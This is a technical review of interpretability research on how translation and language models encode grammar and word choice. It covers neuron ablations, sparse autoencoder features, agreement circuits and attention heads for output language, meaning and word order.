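| Expected category | Selected neurons off | Same number of random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The difference is very large for about 1 per cent of the neurons, but the random neurons used as a control match them only in number per layer. The researchers had selected neurons for their influence on the next word, so switching them off should change that word more than switching off random neurons would. A control set with equal influence but no preference for a category would be much more informative. The neurons that failed the chi-squared test would be good candidates because they had passed every earlier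 step.

The study also leaves out cases where the word changed but its category did not. Suppose switching off the selected neurons changed the next word in 80 per cent of cases, and switching off random ones changed it in 7 per cent (invented numbers). About half of the changed words would have changed category in both conditions, so the selected neurons would have a stronger effect, but not one more specific to grammar. If switching off the selected neurons changed the word in only 45 per cent of cases, nearly every changed word would have changed category, and the evidence for a grammatical role would be much stronger. The researchers could count the changes within a category from the same outputs.

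Switching off all the neurons together also doesn't show whether different neurons serve nouns and verbs. A separate ablation for each category could test this, but it would cover only part of sentence structure, because a model could produce a verb wherever one belongs and still get the agreement or the voice wrong.

### An ablation test for translation

These studies suggest how to test a translation model. A researcher would need two sets of candidate neurons, one for word choice and one for sentence structure, that are equally important to translation overall. After switching off each set, the researcher would have to score word choice and sentence structure separately.

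Swapping one test word for another should leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The German nouns "Wand" (the wall of a room) and "Mauer" (a free-standing wall) are both feminine, so the choice between them does not affect the article. To test structure, the researcher could use the same verb with singular and plural subjects, as in "das Buch wurde" and "die Bücher wurden", and add pairs of active and passive sentences.

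The lexical set would contain the decoder neurons that most affect the preference for the right word across many pairs, such as "Wand" over "Mauer". The structural set would contain those that most affect the preference for the correct form, such as "wurde" over "wurden". In the last layer, output-weight projection gives each neuron's contribution directly. For earlier layers, the researcher could use the estimate from the study of hierarchical grammars, which needs only two source sentences and the rate at which the preference changes.

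The final test must use new sentences, chosen differently for each set of neurons. The same agreement rule applies to thousands of verbs, so switching off the structural set should also damage agreement with verbs that weren't used to select it. The lexical set should be tested on the same word pairs in new sentences, because there is no reason to expect a neuron that favours "Wand" to affect the translation of "bank".

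To make the sets equally important, the researcher could remove the strongest neurons from each until both ablations raise the model's loss on ordinary translations by the same amount. Kong and colleagues' perplexity-matched control follows the same principle. But function words and punctuation make up a large part of any text, so overall loss could overstate the importance of the structural set. The researcher could reduce this problem by averaging the loss separately over function words and content words, then weighting the two averages equally. Ablating random sets from the same layers, enlarged until they raise the loss by the same amount, would show which of the two tasks suffers more from damage in general.

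BLEU would not work as a score because it mixes words with their order. A better method would compare the dictionary forms of the content words with a reference, and check voice, agreement and word order separately. For "The book was taken by her", the scores could look like this:

| Translation | Content words | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Das Buch wurde von ihr genommen | Correct | Correct |
| Das Buch wurde von ihr geholt | Different verb | Correct |
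| Das Buch nahm sie | Correct | Active instead of passive |
| Das Buch wurden von ihr genommen | Correct | Wrong agreement |

One early mistake can change the rest of the translation, so the researcher should also give the decoder the correct beginning and compare the scores of two possible next tokens. After "Das Buch", for example, the intact model should score "wurde" higher than "wurden". The gap between the two scores is a more sensitive measure than accuracy because it can reveal damage too small to reverse their order.

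If removing the lexical set lowered word accuracy by 18 points and structural accuracy by 6, and removing the structural set lowered them by 5 and 15, the result would be a double dissociation. If removing the structural set instead lowered them by 12 and 8, both ablations would harm words more, and the experiment would not show that the supposed structural neurons matter more for structure than for words. The two tasks should also start at similar accuracy, well below 100 per cent and well above chance. Otherwise, accuracy on one could have more room to fall, as it did for the hierarchical grammars.

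The ablation should test setting each neuron to its average value as well as to zero, because zero may be unusual for some neurons and disturb later layers. A negative result would be inconclusive, since other neurons may take over when one set is removed. Removing more and more neurons would help detect this.

### Token patterns or syntactic units

Even a clear double dissociation would have two possible readings. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", and that these patterns don't fit the categories of linguistics even though people can often describe them in linguistic terms. On this reading, a set of structural neurons would be a collection of patterns that involve certain tokens and happen to matter for the test sentences.

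Niu and colleagues start their argument from a method that other researchers had used to find neurons for facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. It scores neurons in almost the same way as Saki Norouzi and colleagues do. Niu and colleagues applied it to BERT with sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", and found one neuron that was important for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". This looks like strong evidence for neurons that represent grammatical number.

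Niu and colleagues found that suppressing "fact neurons" and "grammar neurons" mostly shifted word probabilities and had only a limited effect on which word the model preferred. They also found that the method used to identify these neurons picks up superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. Since the method finds both kinds of neurons equally well, finding a few neurons this way is not evidence of a separate mechanism for grammar.

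The linguist Boleda (2025) sees near-discrete syntactic units in language models, which are otherwise distributed systems. On this view, some neurons could correspond closely to a grammatical category, even if most do not.

The two readings predict different translation errors. If the structural neurons store token patterns, removing neurons that promote "wurde" should also damage the active sentence "Sie wurde Ärztin" ("She became a doctor"), but do less damage to passives that use other forms, such as "Das Buch wird genommen" ("The book is being taken"). If the neurons represent the passive itself, removing them should affect "wird" and "worden" in passive sentences, but not "wurde" when it means "became".

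The results from language models give each reading some support. Kong and colleagues' neuron for "and" and the concentration of damage on function words both fit the token-pattern reading. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units shared by several kinds of agreement, which are harder to explain by particular tokens because each kind involves different words. But they counted the shared units and did not test whether removing them damages all kinds of agreement while leaving word choice intact.

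Voice appears to be encoded in a distributed way in the English-German encoder, but this finding concerns residual dimensions, not feed-forward neurons, so it does not settle which of the two readings is right. A grammatical function could also be nearly discrete without being located in any neuron, since the circuits that handle agreement include attention heads.

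## Attention heads and learned features as alternatives to neurons

If attention heads take part in agreement, a single neuron may be the wrong unit for studying sentence structure. Researchers have also studied the heads themselves and features, which are directions in a model's activations that a second network learns to pick out. The studies below examine language models, several of them during translation, rather than encoder-decoder translation models.

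### Neurons that belong to several features

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* cites a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No single label fits this neuron, but the model may still distinguish the four kinds of text if each one activates a different combination of neurons.

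Suppose a vector has two coordinates, and that a plural subject adds (0.6, 0.8) to it and a passive clause adds (0.8, −0.6). The first coordinate rises in both cases, so on its own it seems to respond to both plurals and passives. For a passive clause with a plural subject, the vector is (1.4, 0.2). Its dot product with each of the two directions is 1, so an analyst who knows the directions can tell that both properties are present, and how strongly.

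In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance, and there are probably more of them than coordinates. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from millions of recorded activations. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + ε

Each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength, b is a constant vector and ε is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training makes ε small and penalises the strengths, so only a few features are active for any one token.

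A feed-forward layer has the same form, since each neuron adds its output weights in proportion to its activation. But the model computes with its neurons, whereas the features exist only in the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a problem called absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a plural feature might not activate on "children" because a feature for that word already covers the plural. The plural feature would then look less grammatical than it is, and the word feature would look more lexical than it is.

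The survey also gives a rule for telling grammatical features from lexical ones, and the rule works for neurons too. A grammatical feature should still track the same grammatical contrast when the words change, but a lexical feature may stop responding.

### Number, gender and tense across languages

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* reports a search for grammatical features in the language models Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the residual stream in the middle of each model, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text. They also trained probes to predict properties such as number, gender and tense from the same layer, with a separate probe for each property in each of 23 languages. For each probe, they estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected its predictions and kept the 32 with the largest estimated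 effects.

Different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Features for different properties overlapped by only 14 per cent on average, but those for masculine and singular overlapped by 41 per cent. The researchers attribute this larger overlap to words such as French "il", which mark both properties.

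In Llama, removing all the features that at least two languages shared lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64 per cent, so the probes relied mostly on a small group of features. But the researchers had selected the features for their effect on these same probes, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses them. Each probe's input was also the sum of a sentence's token vectors. Long sentences have larger sums and are more likely to contain a plural noun or a past-tense verb, so features that track length could have raised the probes' accuracy.

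The translation experiment is a better test of what the model uses. For each of the three properties, the researchers picked one shared feature whose activations were easy to interpret, then fixed it at a multiple of its highest observed value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They left the error term ε unchanged so that the autoencoder's mistakes did not affect the translation. Fixing one feature often changed the property in the output, for example from present to past tense, but for some properties it was not enough. The predictions of probes for the other properties rarely changed.

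This is good evidence that features found with mostly English text can control grammar in other languages, which makes it unlikely that they only detect particular words. It is weaker evidence that the features are selective, because an intervention that changes nothing also leaves the other properties the same and so gets a perfect selectivity score. The score also covers only grammar. If the number feature turned "das Haus" (the house) into "die Gebäude" (the buildings), the change would count as perfectly selective even though the noun had changed too.

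They also had to tune the strength for each property and language, and some translations broke down. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the model's output.

### Neurons and features on the same tests

The extra work of training an autoencoder would clearly be worthwhile if its features were much easier to interpret than neurons. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared features and neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for autoencoders. They treated each feed-forward neuron as a feature, with the neuron's activation as the feature's strength and its output weights as the direction.

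One test trains a classifier on a few selected units to predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment. Another measures absorption for simple concepts, such as words that begin with "S", with lower scores being better. Others measure whether a language model can summarise in words what activates a unit and then predict its activations, and whether changing one attribute of an entity leaves the others alone. These are the classifier and absorption scores for the middle layer of two models:

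| Model | Units | Classifier accuracy | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Autoencoder features | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Untrained model | 0.798 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoencoder features | 0.879 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All neurons | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten most active neurons | 0.832 | 0.000 |
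| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained model | 0.837 | 0.002 |

Ye and colleagues found that neurons and autoencoder features had similar ranges of scores on all eight measures, though the features did slightly better on some. People who inspected the units by hand found recognisable concepts about equally easily in both.

However, the untrained models scored almost as well as the trained ones. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its classifier accuracy of 0.80 cannot mean that its units represent concepts. Its absorption was also close to zero, so low absorption does not show that the units are good either. Neurons and features may look alike on these two tests partly because the tests hardly distinguish good units from bad ones.

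The ten most active neurons reproduced only 16 per cent of the variation in the Gemma layer's output and 24 per cent in Llama's, while the autoencoders reproduced 70 and 59 per cent. Naming a few neurons therefore describes little of what either layer does.

Ye and colleagues also compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with sparsely active units. Most of the transcoder's features had no similar neuron. The researchers suspect that the transcoder creates new features instead of recovering the layer's own. But the mismatch would also occur if neurons mix several features and the transcoder separates them correctly.

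None of the properties Ye and colleagues describe in these tests concerns sentence structure. Their results are a good reason not to dismiss neurons, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison with properties such as voice and agreement to learn which unit suits syntax.

### The components that translate a word

Attention heads are easier to compare with neurons, because both are parts of the original model. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads and feed-forward layers that matter when Llama-2-7B translates a single word. Their prompts had the form "English: book - Chinese:", with the language name in Chinese. In a matching prompt, they replaced that name with "Nothing" to remove the request for a translation.

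They used path patching, a form of activation patching that restricts where a change can spread. They ran the model on the translation prompt, replaced one component's output with its output from the "Nothing" prompt, and held the other components at their original values. If the score of the correct translation fell, the component had been contributing to it. The method largely misses components that work through later attention heads, so an early layer can matter even if its measured effect is small.

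Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of the heads changed the score by more than 1 per cent. Most of these heads were in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Some attended to the source word, some to the language names and colons, and some to neighbouring tokens. Language pairs with the same source or target language shared over 60 per cent of their important heads. Zhang and colleagues also found that training only 64 heads improved translation about as much as training the whole model.

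Feed-forward layers had little effect up to layer 14, but each one after layer 15 had an effect of more than 5 per cent. The final one changed the correct word's score by as much as 70 per cent. This could support Ruiz Wilson's decision to study the last feed-forward layer of NLLB-200, but it doesn't show that the layer determines the word. The measure tracks one token's score without comparing it with those of other candidates, so the layer may have raised the scores of all Chinese tokens and determined only the language.

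### Target language and meaning

Word translation leaves out sentence structure. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied the translation of whole sentences in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They tested 20 directions, between English and ten other languages. Each prompt contained five sentences with their translations and then a new sentence, with no instruction, so the model had to work out the task from the examples.

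The researchers damaged the prompt in two ways. They replaced the example translations either with correct translations into several other languages, to remove the target language, or with unrelated sentences in the right language, to remove the correspondence in meaning. They then copied each head's average activation from intact prompts into a damaged one and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. They did this at the position where the intact and damaged prompts led to the most different predictions.

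In both cases, fewer than 1 per cent of heads had a large effect. The researchers call the two groups language heads and translation heads, but "meaning heads" is a clearer name for the second. They describe the groups as mostly separate. Among the top 5 per cent of heads for each purpose, 13 per cent of all the heads in either group were in both. This means that about 23 per cent of each group also belonged to the other, compared with an expected 5 per cent for random groups of that size, so some heads probably matter for both.

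Switching off heads in Gemma-3-12B had different effects depending on the direction of translation:

| Heads switched off | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Output mixes several languages | Right language, quality falls gradually |
| Meaning heads | Quality falls gradually, with repeats of the source | Right language, quality falls sharply |

Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's mostly English training. In their view, English is its default, so it needs the language heads mainly to write other languages. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. They also added the average outputs of about 1 per cent of the heads in each group to a prompt without examples or instructions. The model then translated about as well as when they asked it to. Adding only one group's outputs did not work well.

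Their results also show how much the choice of damaged prompt matters. Four of the five most important heads that Zhang and colleagues found for English to Chinese were language heads in this analysis, which makes sense because the "Nothing" prompt had removed the name of the target language. The most important of the five had almost no effect here.

Neither group of heads is specifically lexical or syntactic. German vocabulary and German word order both depend on the decision to write German, so a language head could influence both. The meaning heads also cover both word choice and sentence structure. If a model translates "The dog bit the man" with the German for "The cat bit the man", it has chosen the wrong noun. If it writes "Den Hund biss der Mann", the nouns are right, but the cases make the man the one who bites. Both errors change the meaning, and unrelated example sentences remove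 the evidence for both kinds of correspondence.

In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found features for another part of the task, starting to translate at all. They used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B-IT, which turn 2,304 coordinates into 16,384 features per layer. In a sample of English-Chinese prompts, 1,004 features were active at least 60 per cent of the time. They kept the 45 whose directions were most closely aligned with one another.

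Switching off the selected features in layer 25 raised the share of unfaithful outputs, such as empty answers or text in the wrong language, by 48 percentage points. Amplifying one feature from layer 12 lowered that share from 19 to 10 per cent for Chinese and from 42 to 29 per cent for Arabic, although the feature was found using only Chinese. Amplifying it also made the model write more of the phrases it usually uses to introduce a translation.

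### An agreement circuit that ends in a neuron

Subject-verb agreement is the clearest case of heads and neurons working together on syntax. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced how the language model Gemma 2B predicts the verb form after a subject. For example, "The executive that embarrassed the manager" needs "has", while "The executives that embarrassed the manager" needs "have". They copied activations from one version into the other and measured how much the gap between the model's scores for the two verb forms changed.

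In early layers, copying the activations at the subject noun was enough to change the verb. In layer 13, information about whether the subject was singular or plural reached the position where the model predicts the verb, mainly through one attention head. The head's output varied along a single direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Feed-forward neurons in the same layer and the next few then responded to this direction.

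One of them, neuron 2069 in layer 13, contributed far more than any other neuron in its layer. Gemma uses gated feed-forward layers, where a neuron's activation is a product:

activation = g(x·p) × (x·q)

Here p and q are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and g is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The second factor, x·q, can be negative, so the neuron can subtract its output weights as well as add them. As an invented example, suppose g(x·p) is 2 and the attention head makes x·q equal to 1.5 for plural subjects and −1.5 for singular ones. The activation is then 3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones. If the output weights have a projected value of 0.5 for "are" and −0.5 for "is", the neuron puts "are" ahead by 3 after a plural subject and "is" ahead by 3 after a singular one.

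A ReLU neuron, like those in the original translation transformer, could favour "are" after plural subjects but would output zero after singular ones, so the model would need another neuron for "is" or a general preference for the singular.

The input to neuron 2069 shows that it is the last step of a syntactic computation, in which the model has found the subject and carried its number to the verb. An analyst who used only output-weight projection might call it a word-choice neuron, because the resulting list looks like a set of common verb forms, with "are", "were" and "aren" at one end and "is", "has" and "was" at the other.

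The test sentences used only forms of "be" and "have", so neuron 2069 may not affect agreement in other verbs, such as "walk" and "walks". Ferrando and Costa-jussà calculated its contribution to the verb's score but did not report switching it off. A neuron in layer 17 is more general. It is active only after plural subjects, and it promotes plural forms of many verbs in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French, including "continúan" (they continue), "avevano" (they had) and "terão" (they will have). These words have little in common except that they are plural verbs outside English, so the neuron is much harder to explain as a detector for one word.

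To test the attention head's causal role, the researchers took the number direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model read Spanish ones. This turned singular predictions plural, and subtracting the direction turned plural predictions singular. In the example they print, the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" disappeared from the ten most likely tokens, and the plural forms "son" and "eran" appeared. All five are forms of "ser" (to be), and most of the other likely tokens stayed the same. The shift therefore changed the verb's number but not the choice of verb. The probes in the translation experiment could not test for this kind of selectivity.

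Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a similar attention head. In Gemma 2 2B, steering fully reversed the Spanish predictions only for plural subjects. The study covers one model family and two languages with many similar constructions.

In August 2026, Gidi and colleagues published a study of agreement heads in 29 languages and five model families. They scored each head on how much it raised the correct form's logit and on how far it restored the gap between the correct ending and the wrong one. Heads were more similar across languages on the second score. A head can raise the correct form's logit in many ways, for example by favouring all verbs in that language, but it can restore the gap only by affecting the choice of ending. The part of the process closest to pure agreement is therefore the part that languages share most.

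Gidi and colleagues also report that shared heads attend to the same kinds of tokens in different languages, with a similarity of 0.93. They divided attention into only three parts (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and the last part received about 69 per cent, so this figure is less impressive than it looks. If they measured similarity as the cosine between these profiles, the average profiles of languages with and without conjugation would score about 0.98, even though they describe those profiles as clearly different. They did not study feed-forward layers, so it remains unknown whether the neurons that read the number signal are shared as widely.

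### Word order, output language and content

Agreement changes the form of words, but syntax also determines their order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (September 2026) tests whether language models determine word order separately from the output language. It covers mGPT 1.3B, Aya Expanse 8B and Llama 3 8B, and three contrasts: adjective before or after noun, verb before or after object, and modal verb before or after infinitive.

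In one example, the model translates "I saw the green car" into French and has already written "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture" (car), because this adjective follows the noun in French. In a second prompt, the model translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the next word should be "rode" (red). The researchers copied the activations of one layer from the Dutch prompt into the French one. Llama's most likely next word depended on the layer:

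| Layer copied | Next word | Word order | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture (car) | French | French | Green car |
| From 14 | verte (green) | Dutch | French | Green car |
| From 17 | groene (green) | Dutch | Dutch | Green car |
| From 19 | rode (red) | Dutch | Dutch | Red chair |

The French word "verte" is the most interesting result because it combines Dutch word order with French vocabulary. Across three models and three contrasts, the largest effect on word order came at an earlier layer than the largest effect on language in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama with verbs and objects, both came at the same layer. The largest effect on content always came last.

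The average effects on word order were small. Copying the best layer raised the probability of a word like "verte" by 0.05 to 0.10 in Aya and Llama, compared with 0.31 to 0.65 for a complete switch of order, language and content. In mGPT the rise was at most 0.02, so the three cases from that model provide very little evidence about which decision comes first. Five of the other six cases support a separate word-order stage.

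A second method gives some support. The researchers projected the middle layers' activations onto the vocabulary and found English words in the target language's order. When Llama translated "den roten Apfel" (the red apple) from German into French, the middle layers favoured "apple" over "red", as French order requires, before any French word appeared. mGPT had no such English stage.

The sequence may reflect when information reaches the end of the prompt, not when the model works it out. Copying an early layer changes nothing, so the copied activations evidently don't include the source sentence. If the researchers copy layer 14, later attention heads can still fetch "green car" from the original prompt, so the content changes only when they copy a layer after that step. The model could have analysed the source sentence's content much earlier, at the source words.

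The researchers also looked for heads that control word order. In Llama and Aya, one head in the critical layer had most of the effect. They replaced this head's output with its average output for another target language. When the original target was French, using the average for Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, made little difference. Using the German average shifted the prediction towards the adjective without making German words more likely. This shift was small, as one might expect from changing a single head. It was weaker in Aya, and it disappeared in both models when the original target language was German. In mGPT, the strongest head also affected the output language.

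Of the work on translation in language models described here, this design comes closest to separating structure from words, but it defines "syntax" and "content" narrowly. "Syntax" means word order, and the test examines only the next word. A model that writes "verte" has chosen an adjective, but the test doesn't check whether it would then write "voiture" and complete the Dutch order. "Content" means the object and colour the sentence describes, so a choice between "Haus" and "Gebäude" for the same building would not count as a change in any of the three categories.

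The paper does not examine neurons either, but the Gemma study suggests how to look for word-order neurons. A researcher could compare the output of Llama's word-order head with the input weights of later feed-forward neurons and check which of those neurons favour nouns over adjectives. They would qualify as word-order neurons only if they did this for many nouns and in several languages, and if switching them off changed the order of the words but not which words the model uses.
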